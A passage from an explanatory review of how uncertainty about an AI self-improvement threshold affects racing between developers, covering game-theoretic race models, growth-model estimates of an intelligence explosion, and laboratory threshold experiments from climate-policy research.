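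Their results favour openness early in a race, when researchers are still searching among many ideas, and secrecy near the end. This advice is hard to follow when nobody knows how far away the end is. If the first laboratory past the self-improvement threshold gains a lead that nobody can close, a small advantage just before the threshold decides the race. A government would need to know something about where the threshold is before it could tell whether publishing the laboratories' positions was safe.

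It would also need to know what the racers believe. In the model, both states know how decisive the race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that without that knowledge, a state might cut corners merely because it thinks its rival considers small leads decisive. Exaggerated claims of rapid and certain progress could then make a race more dangerous.

In the model, the risk of disaster is higher in all three information scenarios if the loser can cause one too, for instance by testing its own unfinished system. Each state then controls only part of the danger and invests less in safety. This version may be more realistic for AI, since any laboratory might cross a disaster threshold, whether or not it wins the market.

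News that a lagging state is catching up can be good or bad for safety, depending on how hostile the rivals are. *Safety Not Guaranteed* analyses when states deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe. If the rivals are bitter enemies and the laggard is fairly close to the leader, the laggard takes the risk of deploying it, and the shared risk falls if the laggard catches up. If they are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is weak, the laggard holds back until it has caught up.

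### Doubt about who will win and doubt about whether anyone can

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* concludes that technological uncertainty makes pausing more attractive. In its model, racing carries a 15 percent chance of losing control of the resulting superintelligence, while pausing is slower but safe. The outcome depends on the winner's advantage, the harm from losing control, the capability gap Δ, and σ, which the paper describes as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible.

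For two equally capable states, the paper's formulas give the following ranges. Winning safely has a value of 1, so a cost of 2 means losing control would be twice as bad as winning safely is good.

| Uncertainty σ | Winner's advantage | Only racing is an equilibrium | Racing and pausing are both equilibria | Only pausing is an equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | Cost below 1.6 | 1.6 to 8.9 | Above 8.9 |
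| 0.2 | 1 | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 2.2 | Above 2.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | Below 0.8 | 0.8 to 5.9 | Above 5.9 |

If the uncertainty doubles, a state would pause regardless of what its rival does at any cost above 2.2, rather than only above 8.9. Reducing the winner's advantage also encourages pausing, though less at the upper end.

The appendix shows, however, that σ measures how much luck affects who wins, not doubt about feasibility. If both states pause, or if both race, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)) and the laggard wins otherwise, so somebody always wins, however large σ is. σ is the inverse of decisiveness in Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, so a σ of 0.1 corresponds to a decisiveness of 10. The finding that uncertainty favours pausing is therefore about unpredictable winners, and we can infer little from it about an unknown threshold.

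Real doubt about feasibility, by contrast, would not change any state's best choice in the model. Suppose superintelligence is possible with probability f, and that racing and pausing both have a payoff of zero if it is impossible. Every gain and loss in the model is then multiplied by f, which doesn't change which option is better. A state that would race if it were certain that superintelligence was possible would still race if it thought the chance was 10 percent. Feasibility affects the decision only if racing also has costs or benefits that don't depend on reaching superintelligence, such as the price of data centres or the profits from selling weaker systems along the way.

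### What changes when the threshold seems nearer

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models a race between two countries that earn returns until AGI arrives. Each country chooses between a baseline pace and an accelerated one, and its returns depend on both countries' pace. AGI arrives in each round with a fixed probability. Accelerating makes a country more likely to get there first but creates a risk for both.

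Suppose both countries keep to the baseline, and one considers accelerating for the rest of the race. Accelerating would give that country a net gain of 5 when AGI arrives, because the greater chance of being first outweighs the added risk. In each round before then, the country would lose 1, perhaps because customers avoid unreliable products. It keeps to the baseline only if the chance that AGI arrives in a given round is below one in six. A measurement that raised the estimate of that chance from 10 to 30 percent would therefore end the countries' cooperation.

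Reversing the sign of both numbers reverses the conclusion. Accelerating now gains the country 1 more per round but leaves it 5 worse off when AGI arrives, because the added risk outweighs the better chance of being first. The country keeps to the baseline only if the chance of arrival is above one in six, and the same measurement would make cooperation possible. The two games with a near or far threshold show the same contrast.

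Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries know all the payoffs and probabilities. Their model shows how a different belief would change behaviour, but not how the countries would react to uncertain or conflicting evidence. They also assume a constant hazard rate of arrival, as in the memoryless races.

Racers may offset the effect of information about the threshold by changing how far they go. In *Informational Effects in Conflict Escalation*, Sorokin and Winter (2026) model two parties that escalate a confrontation until one concedes or they reach a random disaster threshold. The party that concedes gets a payoff of 1, and the other gets 1 plus its benefit from prevailing. Both get 0 in a disaster. Each party has a private estimate of its own benefit, and nobody knows where the threshold is, only how likely it is to lie at each level.

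The chance of disaster in this model doesn't depend on where the threshold is likely to lie. Evidence that it was closer than the parties had thought would make them concede sooner, by just enough to leave the overall risk unchanged. When their benefits are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, that risk is 13 percent. The result doesn't cover a measurement that reveals the threshold's exact location, which would let the parties stop just short of it.

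Better knowledge of one's own stakes reduces the risk. If each party can judge its benefit only roughly, so that its estimates range from 0.25 to 0.75 instead of from 0 to 1, the average stays the same but the chance of disaster rises from 13 to 16 percent. With sharper estimates, parties with little to gain realise it and concede early, and in the model one early concession is enough to end the danger. If the stakes themselves rise, so that benefits lie between 0.5 and 1.5, the chance of disaster is 27 percent. For AI developers, this suggests studying how much winning is worth, though one developer's concession may not end the danger if its rival keeps building.

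Regulators may need to know how far away the threshold is, even when racers would misuse that information. *To regulate or not* (2019) finds that the best safety rules depend on how long the race will last. If powerful AI is far off, encouraging developers to take risks can, under some conditions, benefit society more than requiring them to follow safety rules. A regulator that misjudged the distance could therefore impose the wrong policy.

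Racers and regulators may also be uncertain about the distance because they receive false or conflicting reports. AI companies have reasons to exaggerate how close self-improvement is when they are raising money, and to understate it when they want to avoid regulation. *The Conditional Value of Costly Information in Collective-Risk Dilemmas* (2026) examines whether a group gains when its members pay to learn the location of a shared threshold, and whether members who share what they learn protect the others from misinformation.

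### Warnings that also reveal progress

Ding models a laboratory that has proof of a dangerous capability and must decide whether to publish a warning. The warning lets others prepare defences, but it also suggests to a rival that the laboratory is advanced. The rival then weighs the confirmed danger, which is a reason for caution, against the greater value of catching up.

In Ding's numerical example, 70 percent of the laboratories that find such proof are advanced, and the rival will accelerate if it is at least 60 percent sure that it faces an advanced one. If every laboratory with proof had to publish it, the rival would always accelerate. When publication is voluntary, advanced laboratories keep quiet more often because they have more to lose. With a moderate reward for reporting, 18 percent of advanced laboratories publish a warning, compared with 28 percent of the others. Knowing this,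 the rival is exactly 60 percent sure that a laboratory that warns is advanced, and it accelerates after 61 percent of warnings.

These warnings still reduce the chance of an accident slightly, because the better defences outweigh the extra racing. Paying laboratories more to report can reverse this. With a larger reward, 33 percent of advanced laboratories and 50 percent of the others publish their findings, but the rival accelerates after every warning, and accidents become more likely than if nobody could warn. Without an outside reward, a laboratory warns only if it expects the better defences to reduce the danger more than the rival's acceleration increases it, so voluntary warnings make accidents less likely. This is guaranteed only if the laboratory shares fully in the harm. A company that mainly wanted to protect its own customers might publish a warning that made everyone else less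 safe.

In Ding's model, a somewhat larger reward leads laboratories to issue more warnings. An observer could easily miss the extra racing that results, because all the warnings are accurate and advanced laboratories still issue 60 percent of them. The only sign is that the rival accelerates after a larger share of the warnings. The example turns out much better if laboratories can also warn defenders confidentially, because the rival then accelerates after only 8 percent of public warnings.

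The rival in this model speeds up because it can still catch the leader. Ding notes that news of the laboratory's progress would instead discourage the rival if the lead were too large to close. A warning that the threshold is near could therefore slow a distant follower and speed up a close one, even if both fully believed what it said about the danger.

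## Estimates of whether and when AI research becomes self-sustaining

Racers can respond to news about the self-improvement threshold only if someone can estimate where it is. The main attempts use growth models, which economists built to explain how new ideas make economies grow. Several researchers have recently fitted these models to data on AI, and their estimates fall on both sides of the threshold.

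### The returns condition

Suppose AI systems do all of a laboratory's research on a fixed number of chips. If the laboratory's software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. But ideas get harder to find, so each doubling of efficiency takes more work than the last. The returns to research, r, are the number of times efficiency doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. Progress accelerates if r is above 1, because doubling the effort then more than doubles the number of AI researchers. It slows if r is below 1, because the number of researchers grows too slowly to keep up with the rising difficulty.

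The underlying formula comes from a 1995 model by the economist Charles Jones. If A is the efficiency of the software and R is research effort, then

growth rate of A = δ · R^λ · A^(−β)

Here δ is a constant and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. λ is at most 1, and is lower when researchers working in parallel duplicate more of each other's work. When AI does all the research, R is proportional to A, so the growth rate is proportional to A^(λ − β). The growth rate rises with A only if λ is greater than β, which means that r, the ratio λ/β, is greater than 1.

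The research organisation Forethought has published much of the work on this condition. Its paper *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Eth and Davidson, applies the condition to the moment when AI can do every research task. Researchers can estimate r before then from past human research. If efficiency and research effort both grew at steady rates, the added effort must have just offset the rising difficulty, and r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of effort.

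Between 2012 and 2023, the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every 8 months. The cost of running one halved about every 3.6 months from late 2021, though this was partly because chips became cheaper and companies cut their margins. Eth and Davidson settled on a halving time of 6 months for both. They concluded that efficiency was probably growing faster than research effort, with r between 1 and 4. Other software improved less reliably. The efficiency of image recognition doubled every 15 or 16 months, and almost half the algorithms in one general study had barely improved in decades.

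*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) lists other estimates of r, some of which appear in the table. The last column gives the formula's result for a fully automated laboratory whose first doubling of efficiency takes six months and whose AI researchers never duplicate each other's work.

| Source of the data | Central estimate of r | Range | Years to double efficiency ten times |
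|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | 10.3 |
| (Threshold) | 1 | | 5.0 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | 2.9 |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | 1.7 |

Only the language-model range lies entirely above 1. Ten doublings are a thousandfold gain, so a laboratory below the threshold could still make enormous progress within about a decade. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden add two factors that the table leaves out: the jump in speed when AI first takes over all the research, and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits.

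### Capability and efficiency

The returns condition treats research as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli objects that this implies some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

Tadepalli instead divides AI research into tasks. Capability is the share of these tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is research output per unit of computing power on the tasks AI can do, so an AI that improves at a task it could already do becomes more efficient, not more capable. The number of chips and human researchers stays fixed. The tasks are complements, so extra work on one only partly makes up for too little work on another.

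A software intelligence explosion then requires both of the following:

- **Efficiency:** λη > β. AI must become more efficient faster than ideas become harder to find.
- **Capability:** λμ > (1 − σ)β. The share of tasks that only people can do must shrink fast enough to stop those tasks from holding back the rest.

When the level of AI technology rises by 1 percent, efficiency rises by η percent and the human-only share shrinks by μ percent. The parameter σ, between 0 and 1, measures how easily work on one task can make up for a lack of work on another. The higher σ is, the less automation the laboratory needs. Dividing each inequality by its right-hand side gives the efficiency returns, λη/β, and the capability returns, λμ/((1 − σ)β), both of which must be above 1.

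Gains in AI efficiency and the automation of more tasks cannot replace each other. With Tadepalli's central value for σ, 0.61, a laboratory that has automated half its tasks can do at most 6 times as much research as its staff could alone, even with unlimited AI labour. With 90 percent of tasks automated, the limit is about 370 times. The benefit of efficiency gains is therefore limited unless AI keeps taking over more tasks. But more automation is not enough either. If a laboratory has 1,000 human researchers and enough chips to do the work of another 1,000, its total effort cannot exceed that of 2,000 researchers unless efficiency rises. This holds however many tasks its AI learns to do, because the same AI labour has to cover more tasks.

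Unlike Eth and Davidson, Tadepalli doesn't require full automation. In Tadepalli's model, research can accelerate without limit if the human-only share shrinks fast enough, even though that share never reaches zero.

Tadepalli estimated the capability returns from the growth in the length of software tasks that AI can complete, and the efficiency returns from the fall in computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance. Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations, each time drawing a value for every input from its plausible range.

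| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60 to 8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | 56% |
| Both | | | 49% |

An explosion occurred in 49 percent of the simulations. Efficiency returns alone were too low for one in 37 percent, capability returns alone in 7 percent, and both in the remaining 7 percent. Tadepalli warns against treating the 49 percent as the probability of an explosion, because it depends on input ranges chosen to cover the published evidence. The finding that efficiency is more likely to be the obstacle is more robust. Efficiency returns were lower than capability returns in 80 percent of the simulations.

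### Which measurement would help most

In Tadepalli's model, knowing the exact rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 percent of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. Knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24 percent, and the rest depends on how the inputs combine. Explosions occurred in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, compared with 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. Better figures on how quickly AI is moving on to longer tasks would remove almost none of the uncertainty, because the capability condition is usually met by a wide margin.

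Existing measurements of efficiency disagree widely. Tadepalli combines four:

| What the measurement covers | Efficiency gain per year | Efficiency returns if this figure is right |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of running models that reach a fixed science-test score, adjusted for cheaper chips | 3.2 times | 1.36 |
| Computing power for training language models | 2.7 times | 1.15 |
| Computing power for training image classifiers | 2.5 times | 1.07 |
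| Language-model improvements that work equally well at any size | 1.1 times | 0.10 |

Each value in the last column is a growth rate divided by Tadepalli's figure for research effort, which is the growth in laboratory staff, about 2.4 times a year. The central estimate of 1.07 is an average in which the first measurement has half the weight. It would fall to 0.80 if research effort also included computing power for experiments, which has grown faster than staff. The central estimate is only slightly above 1, so reasonable people could use the same data and disagree about whether AI research is already past the threshold.

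Cunningham and colleagues focus instead on how much a better model speeds up the search for the next improvement, which is also unknown. By their figures, doubling algorithmic efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, by about 4.5 points. They estimate that the returns to research are about 1, so the feedback loop sustains itself only if those 4.5 points roughly double research effort. Each point would have to make research about 15 percent more productive.

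Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them suggest that the true figure has been about 9 percent since coding agents arrived. Doubling efficiency would then raise research effort by only about half, and the loop would have about 60 percent of the strength it needs to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that AI research is probably not self-sustaining yet but the loop appears to be getting stronger. They call the calculation very rough.

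A METR note (2026) by two of the paper's authors identifies the effect of better models on research as the most uncertain link. This can be reconciled with Tadepalli's ranking, because the ranking covers only uncertainty about the inputs to a model that assumes a particular way for AI labour to add to human research. Nobody has measured σ directly, for example, so Tadepalli borrows a value from models of the wider economy. Better efficiency data would therefore be the most useful measurement if the model is roughly right, but it would not show whether the model is right.

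### Whether experiments hold research back

Tadepalli's model includes the computing power needed to run AI researchers but not the computing power they need to test their ideas. If computing power for experiments limits progress, a laboratory with a fixed number of chips could add millions of AI researchers and gain little.

Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated how well researchers can make up for a lack of computing power in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They used data from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024, when computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. The elasticity of substitution measures how strongly the laboratories responded to this change by using more computing power per employee. Extra thinking can keep making up for fixed computing power if the elasticity is above 1, but progress eventually reaches a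 maximum speed if it is below 1.

Counting all research computing power gave an elasticity of 2.58, while counting only experiments close in size to the largest models gave −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative value, but the second estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without more of these large experiments.

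An elasticity above 1 leaves the returns condition unchanged. If the elasticity is below 1, research could sustain its own acceleration only if ideas became easier to find as the field advanced. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible, because a fixed number of human researchers could then have set off an explosion without AI.

An elasticity of exactly 1, the case in between, also makes an explosion much harder. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Ho and Whitfill attribute about two thirds of research output to computing power. AI researchers can then expand only the remaining third, so r would have to be above 3 instead of 1. None of the central estimates in the first table is near 3, and only the top of the range for language models is above it.

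The data can't show which count is right. Whitfill and Wu had 27 observations, one for each company and year. They had no direct figures for research computing power, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing power, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of large experiments a company can run, which is the quantity in dispute. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate for OpenAI in the same year, in which experiments took 90 percent of research and development computing power and final training runs took 10 percent. The result would not change if the assumed ratio were wrong by the same factor throughout, but it could change if the true ratio varied over time.

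Davidson replied to an earlier version of the objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The research group Epoch AI had pointed to American manufacturing, where the elasticity between labour and capital is about 0.7. If labour and computing power are equally important in AI research, each elasticity implies a maximum speed:

| Elasticity of substitution | Maximum speed of software progress with unlimited AI researchers and today's chips |
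|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times today's |
| 0.71 | 6 times |
| 0.83 | 32 times |
| 0.87 | about 100 times |
| 0.91 | about 1,000 times |

Davidson finds a maximum below 10 implausible because unlimited researchers of superhuman ability could design better experiments, stop unpromising ones early and learn more from small ones. The manufacturing estimates describe factories that hire more workers, not workers who become smarter or think faster. They also come from cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed by a factor of about two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many factors of ten.

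More efficient algorithms also let a laboratory run more experiments on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu's second calculation excludes this benefit, because the largest models grow along with the efficiency gains, and an experiment near their size needs as much computing power as before. Davidson answers that progress in algorithms has not slowed over the past ten years, even though the world's capacity for such experiments has fallen because the largest training runs have grown faster than the supply of chips. This is good evidence against an elasticity of zero, but weaker evidence about a laboratory with thousands of times more researchers than today, which might be limited by a shortage of experiments more than any laboratory has been so far.

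Davidson guesses that the elasticity lies between 0.83 and 1, so a shortage of computing power would mostly limit the later stages of an explosion. He sees a 10 to 40 percent chance of a very large explosion, in which software gains in under a year are equivalent to multiplying training computing power by at least 100,000. Ho and Whitfill propose replacing these guesses with experiments, such as giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing their progress.

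### Why "how close are we?" may have no single answer

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms approach a danger at some level of technology, so the distance to it is the amount of progress left to make. The threshold in the growth models is a rate of return, and the current ability of a laboratory's AI doesn't determine that rate.

The models also imply different answers about how far the same laboratory is from the threshold. For Eth and Davidson, the remaining distance is the work that AI cannot yet do, and r determines what happens once AI can do it all. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, the feedback loop must become about 1.7 times as strong to sustain itself. In Tadepalli's model, returns are constant, so AI research never crosses a threshold. It is already on a path either to an explosion or to an eventual slowdown, and it may take years to find out which.

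In Burtsev's model, a laboratory can cross the threshold and later fall back below it. The table shows his illustrative scenarios, which all start from the same capability and differ only in how strongly better AI speeds up research. The reproduction numbers follow from his formula.

| Strength of the feedback | Highest reproduction number | Years to AGI | Further years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
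| 0 | 0 | 24 | 72 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 21 | 53 |
| 3 | 1.06 | 13 | 12 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

In the middle row, the reproduction number rises above 1 about a tenth of the way to the limits of the current approach to AI. It falls below 1 again about three tenths of the way there, well before AGI, which Burtsev places at the halfway point. The gain from this brief period lasts. A developer that expected the threshold to be at AGI would expect it too late. A new approach to AI could extend the limits and start another period of self-sustaining progress.

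This changes what racers can infer from uneventful progress. The argument for a rising hazard fits Eth and Davidson's account, in which AI has to take over every research task, but not a threshold that can appear at any level of capability when someone finds a better architecture.

More staff and chips can speed up AI progress without making it self-sustaining, so a company that spends more on them might win a race to a more capable model and still not have a self-improving system.

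A laboratory that measured only its own feedback loop could also misjudge how close the threshold is, because laboratories that learn from one another can cross it together. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, an open network of such laboratories takes 2.8 years to get from AGI to superintelligence, while closed laboratories take 6.1, even though the network's baseline research effort is 20 percent lower.

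### What the growth models leave out

Tadepalli names several limitations besides the omission of experiments. In the model, AI that chose research directions better than any person would count only as more efficient at that task, although some forecasters expect such judgement to drive an explosion. The model also can't describe what happens after full automation. Its data come mostly from years when AI did little research, and the measurements cover different periods.

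Many of the formulas treat improvement as continuous, so above the threshold, progress becomes infinite by a definite date. Nobody takes this literally, but treating improvement as continuous leaves out the time each round takes. In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Ord shows that if each round takes some minimum time, growth cannot become infinite by any date, however large the gains, though it can still be faster than exponential.

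The length of a round limits how quickly a leader can extend its lead. Burtsev's model includes a delay between an improvement and its effect on research. With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a delay of six months, a small advantage takes at least ten months to double, however much the laboratory spends. Rivals and governments would have more time to respond than the continuous formulas imply, unless AI also shortened the rounds.

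An acceleration could also be brief or narrow. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to speed up some parts of model development more than others. For instance, a program that uses a chip at half its maximum efficiency can at most double in speed, and the parts that AI hasn't improved then limit overall progress. AI might also become much better at improving algorithms without becoming much better at other work. Crossing the self-improvement threshold would then bring neither the prize nor the disaster that racers expect.

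Estimates that leave out money may make self-sustaining progress look harder to achieve than it is. Better models bring in more revenue, which pays for the chips and data needed to make still better models. Cunningham and colleagues show that this larger loop can sustain an acceleration even when the software loop is too weak to do so alone, though the acceleration would be slower.

None of these models accounts for developers choosing their speed based on what they learn. The estimates extrapolate from past growth in staff, chips and efficiency, but a company that thought it was just short of the threshold might spend far more than the trend implies, and one that feared a disaster might stop.

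## Laboratory experiments with hidden thresholds and uncertain races

Nobody can observe how developers would react to firm evidence about the self-improvement threshold, but laboratory experiments have tested how people behave when a small threshold is hidden from them. Most of these experiments come from climate policy research. Members of a group contribute money, and everyone suffers a loss if the total falls short of the threshold. In an AI race, a contribution would correspond to progress that a developer gives up, for instance by slowing down for safety work, and contributing too little would correspond to crossing a disaster threshold.

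### An unknown loss and an unknown threshold

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, put 400 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student could use €11 from the experimenters to buy up to 10 cheap chips at €0.10 and up to 10 expensive ones at €1. Each chip contributed earned every group member €0.05. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. A group had only 100 cheap chips available, so it had to buy expensive ones too to reach 150.

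The students first proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, neither of which was binding. They then chose their actual contributions once. In versions where the loss or the threshold was uncertain, a computerised spinning wheel picked the value afterwards, with every value in the range equally likely. Ten groups played each version.

| What the players did not know | Loss per player | Chips needed | Mean group contribution | Groups that escaped the loss |
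|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | €15 | 150 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the loss | €10 to €20 | 150 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold | €15 | 100 to 200 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | €10 to €20 | 100 to 200 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

When the threshold was uncertain, only four of the twenty groups contributed enough to have any chance of avoiding the loss, and the best of them had a 20 percent chance. When the threshold and the loss were both known, two groups failed, each because one member gave far less than pledged.

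The costs explain why the size of the loss made no difference. A fair share of 150 chips is 15, which costs €6 and returns €0.75 to the buyer, so the net cost is €5.25. If the other nine players contribute their shares, the tenth decides whether the group reaches the threshold. In that case, paying €5.25 is worthwhile even if the loss turns out to be only €10.

This uncertainty is mild compared with what AI developers face. The students all knew that missing the threshold would be costly, and all knew the same odds. Some developers, by contrast, doubt that crossing the self-improvement threshold would do any harm. In the experiment, a player who expected to lose less than €5.25 would have had no reason to contribute a full share.

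Players also proposed different targets and kept fewer pledges when the threshold was hidden. When everything was known, 83 percent of players proposed a target of exactly 150 chips, and 98 percent contributed at least what they had pledged. With a hidden threshold, the average proposal rose to 166 while the average contribution fell to 77, and 82 percent of players gave less than they had pledged. The best target for the group was 200, but most players proposed less. Their questionnaire answers suggest that they thought a lower target would be more credible and so persuade others to give more.

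### The dividing line

A range of 100 to 200 is very wide. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) derived how narrow the range would have to be for cooperation to return, then tested their answer.

Suppose a group's total is already inside the range where the threshold might lie, and a player considers buying one more expensive chip. The chip costs €1 and returns €0.05 to the buyer, so its net cost is €0.95. If the range is W chips wide and every value in it is equally likely, the chip lowers the chance of losing €15 by 1/W. That protection is worth 15/W to the buyer. Buying is therefore in the player's own interest if

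15/W ≥ 0.95, or W ≤ 15.8

Barrett and Dannenberg put the dividing line at a range width of 15.8. Below that width, the players are in a coordination game. Each does best to contribute a full share if the others do, but nobody contributing is also an equilibrium, because one player alone cannot bring the total into the range. Above that width, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. One more chip is worth buying for the group at every width in the experiment because it protects ten people, but the buyer pays for it alone.

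Barrett and Dannenberg ran three new versions with 300 more students and compared them with two from 2012. The average threshold was 150 in all five.

| Threshold | Protection from one more chip, to its buyer | Chips that guarantee safety | Mean group contribution | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | €15 for the last chip needed | 150 | 151 | 8 of 10 groups safe |
| 145 to 155 | €1.50 | 155 | 154 | 4 groups safe, 6 with a 30 to 80% chance |
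| (Dividing line) | €0.95 | | | |
| 140 to 160 | €0.75 | 160 | 117 | No group had any chance |
| 135 to 165 | €0.50 | 165 | 113 | No group had any chance |
| 100 to 200 | €0.15 | 200 | 77 | One group had a 7% chance |

Between the second row and the third, the range grew by only 10 chips, but contributions fell by almost a quarter and every group went from some chance of safety to none. Players also kept their pledges less often as the range widened. The share who gave at least what they had pledged was 80 percent with a range of 145 to 155, 55 percent with 140 to 160 and 18 percent with 100 to 200.

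Contributions stayed above zero beyond the line, although the theory predicts that players who care only about their own earnings will contribute nothing there. Many people bought all ten cheap chips, at a net cost of €0.05 each, but none of the expensive chips needed to reach the threshold.

Better threshold information might therefore have no visible effect on outcomes for a long time. Narrowing the range from 100–200 to 140–160 removed 80 percent of the uncertainty and raised contributions by half, but all ten groups still suffered the loss. Someone judging the research by that result would have concluded that measuring the threshold was useless, although slightly more precision would have changed the outcome.

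Under the formula, the precision needed for cooperation also varies from case to case. The widest range that supports cooperation is the loss to one player divided by that player's net cost of contributing one more unit. If the loss doubled to €30, groups could cooperate with a range of up to 31.6 chips. If the net cost doubled instead, they would need an estimate twice as precise. An AI developer gives up revenue and perhaps market position by slowing down, so it might need a very precise estimate unless it also expected to lose heavily in a disaster. Current estimates are far from precise, since Tadepalli's interval for efficiency returns extends well to both sides of the threshold.

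### Unknown odds and early action

Barrett and Dannenberg's players knew that every threshold in the range was equally likely. AI developers don't have agreed odds, a condition economists call ambiguity. *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2014) tested whether ambiguity makes cooperation even harder.

The experimenters gave 180 Magdeburg students €40 each and put them into groups of six. In each of ten rounds, every player contributed €0, €2 or €4 and then saw what the others had given. If the group's total was below the threshold after the last round, each player lost 90 percent of their remaining money. In one version, the threshold was €120. In another, it was equally likely to be any multiple of €20 from €0 to €240. In the third, it was one of the same thirteen values, but nobody knew the odds. The experimenters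 had asked a student in another room to distribute 52 balls among those values, without telling the student why, and they drew one of the balls at the end.

| | Mean group contribution | Lowest and highest | Groups that gave at least €100 | Groups that gave at least €120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known threshold | €121 | €120 and €126 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Unknown threshold, known odds | €101 | €58 and €122 | 6 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
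| Unknown threshold, unknown odds | €83 | €26 and €118 | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

The fall from €121 to €101 isn't evidence of selfishness, because €100 is the total that maximises the group's expected earnings when the odds are known, even though it leaves a 54 percent chance of the loss. Giving more would lower that chance but leave the players with less to protect. Purely self-interested players would have given €40 at most. With a threshold this uncertain, even a group that cooperates perfectly may accept a large risk of disaster.

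When players did not know the odds, average contributions were even lower, and contributions varied much more between groups. The evidence that not knowing the odds lowers contributions is weaker than these averages suggest, because the remaining difference was not statistically significant once Dannenberg and colleagues controlled for groups' initial proposals and contributions.

Under unknown odds, a group's first-round contributions predicted its later ones better than its proposals did. The correlation between first-round and later contributions was 0.78, while average proposals were only weakly related to later contributions. The group that ended with €26 had started with €6, and the one that ended with €118 had started with €14. In the questionnaire, 40 percent of players facing unknown odds said they had given less than planned because others gave little, compared with 3 percent of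 those who knew the threshold.

Dannenberg and colleagues concluded that early contributions work as a credible commitment because they cost something. But groups with more generous members would also contribute more from the start and keep doing so, so the correlation alone doesn't prove that an early sacrifice persuades others. The questionnaire answers suggest that part of the effect is real. For AI, this implies that a developer that visibly slowed down early, to its own disadvantage, might influence its rivals more than one that signed a statement.

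Fernández Domingos and colleagues (2020), in *Timing Uncertainty in Collective Risk Dilemmas Encourages Group Reciprocation and Polarization*, ran a similar game in which players did not know which round would be the last. This uncertainty led players to contribute earlier, respond more to what others gave, and share the burden less equally. Not knowing when time will run out therefore seems less harmful than not knowing how much is enough, perhaps because players can guard against an early finish by acting sooner.

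### How precise a warning must be

In all these games, the players' information about the threshold never changed. A real warning would reach people who had already adapted to uncertainty. Hurlstone, White and Newell tested the effect of such a warning in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals, and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, with 240 students and staff at the University of Western Australia. Their game had the same structure as Dannenberg and colleagues', with Australian dollars, two rounds of pledges and ten groups of six in each version. After five rounds, some groups received an unexpected message that narrowed the range of possible thresholds.

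| Threshold in rounds 1 to 5 | Threshold in rounds 6 to 10 | Mean group contribution | Groups that gave at least $120 | Average chance of escaping the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $120 | $120 | $119 | 9 of 10 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 | $0 to $240 | $101 | 3 of 10 | 42% |
| $0 to $240 | $84 to $156 | $109 | 4 of 10 | 38% |
| $0 to $240 | $108 to $132 | $124 | 7 of 10 | 61% |

After the precise warning, contributions jumped in the sixth round, and over the second half of the game they were clearly higher than in groups that received no warning. The vaguer warning had no statistically reliable effect. The precise warning's effect on safety is less certain than its effect on contributions, because with only ten groups per version, the rise from 42 to 61 percent could be due to chance.

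After the vaguer warning, groups gave slightly more but were no safer. A total of $101 would have given them a 42 percent chance of reaching the threshold under the original range but only 24 percent under the new one, because the message ruled out the low thresholds that a small total might have met. Similarly, a racer who learns that the threshold is not where it would be harmless must do more to stay as safe as it thought it was.

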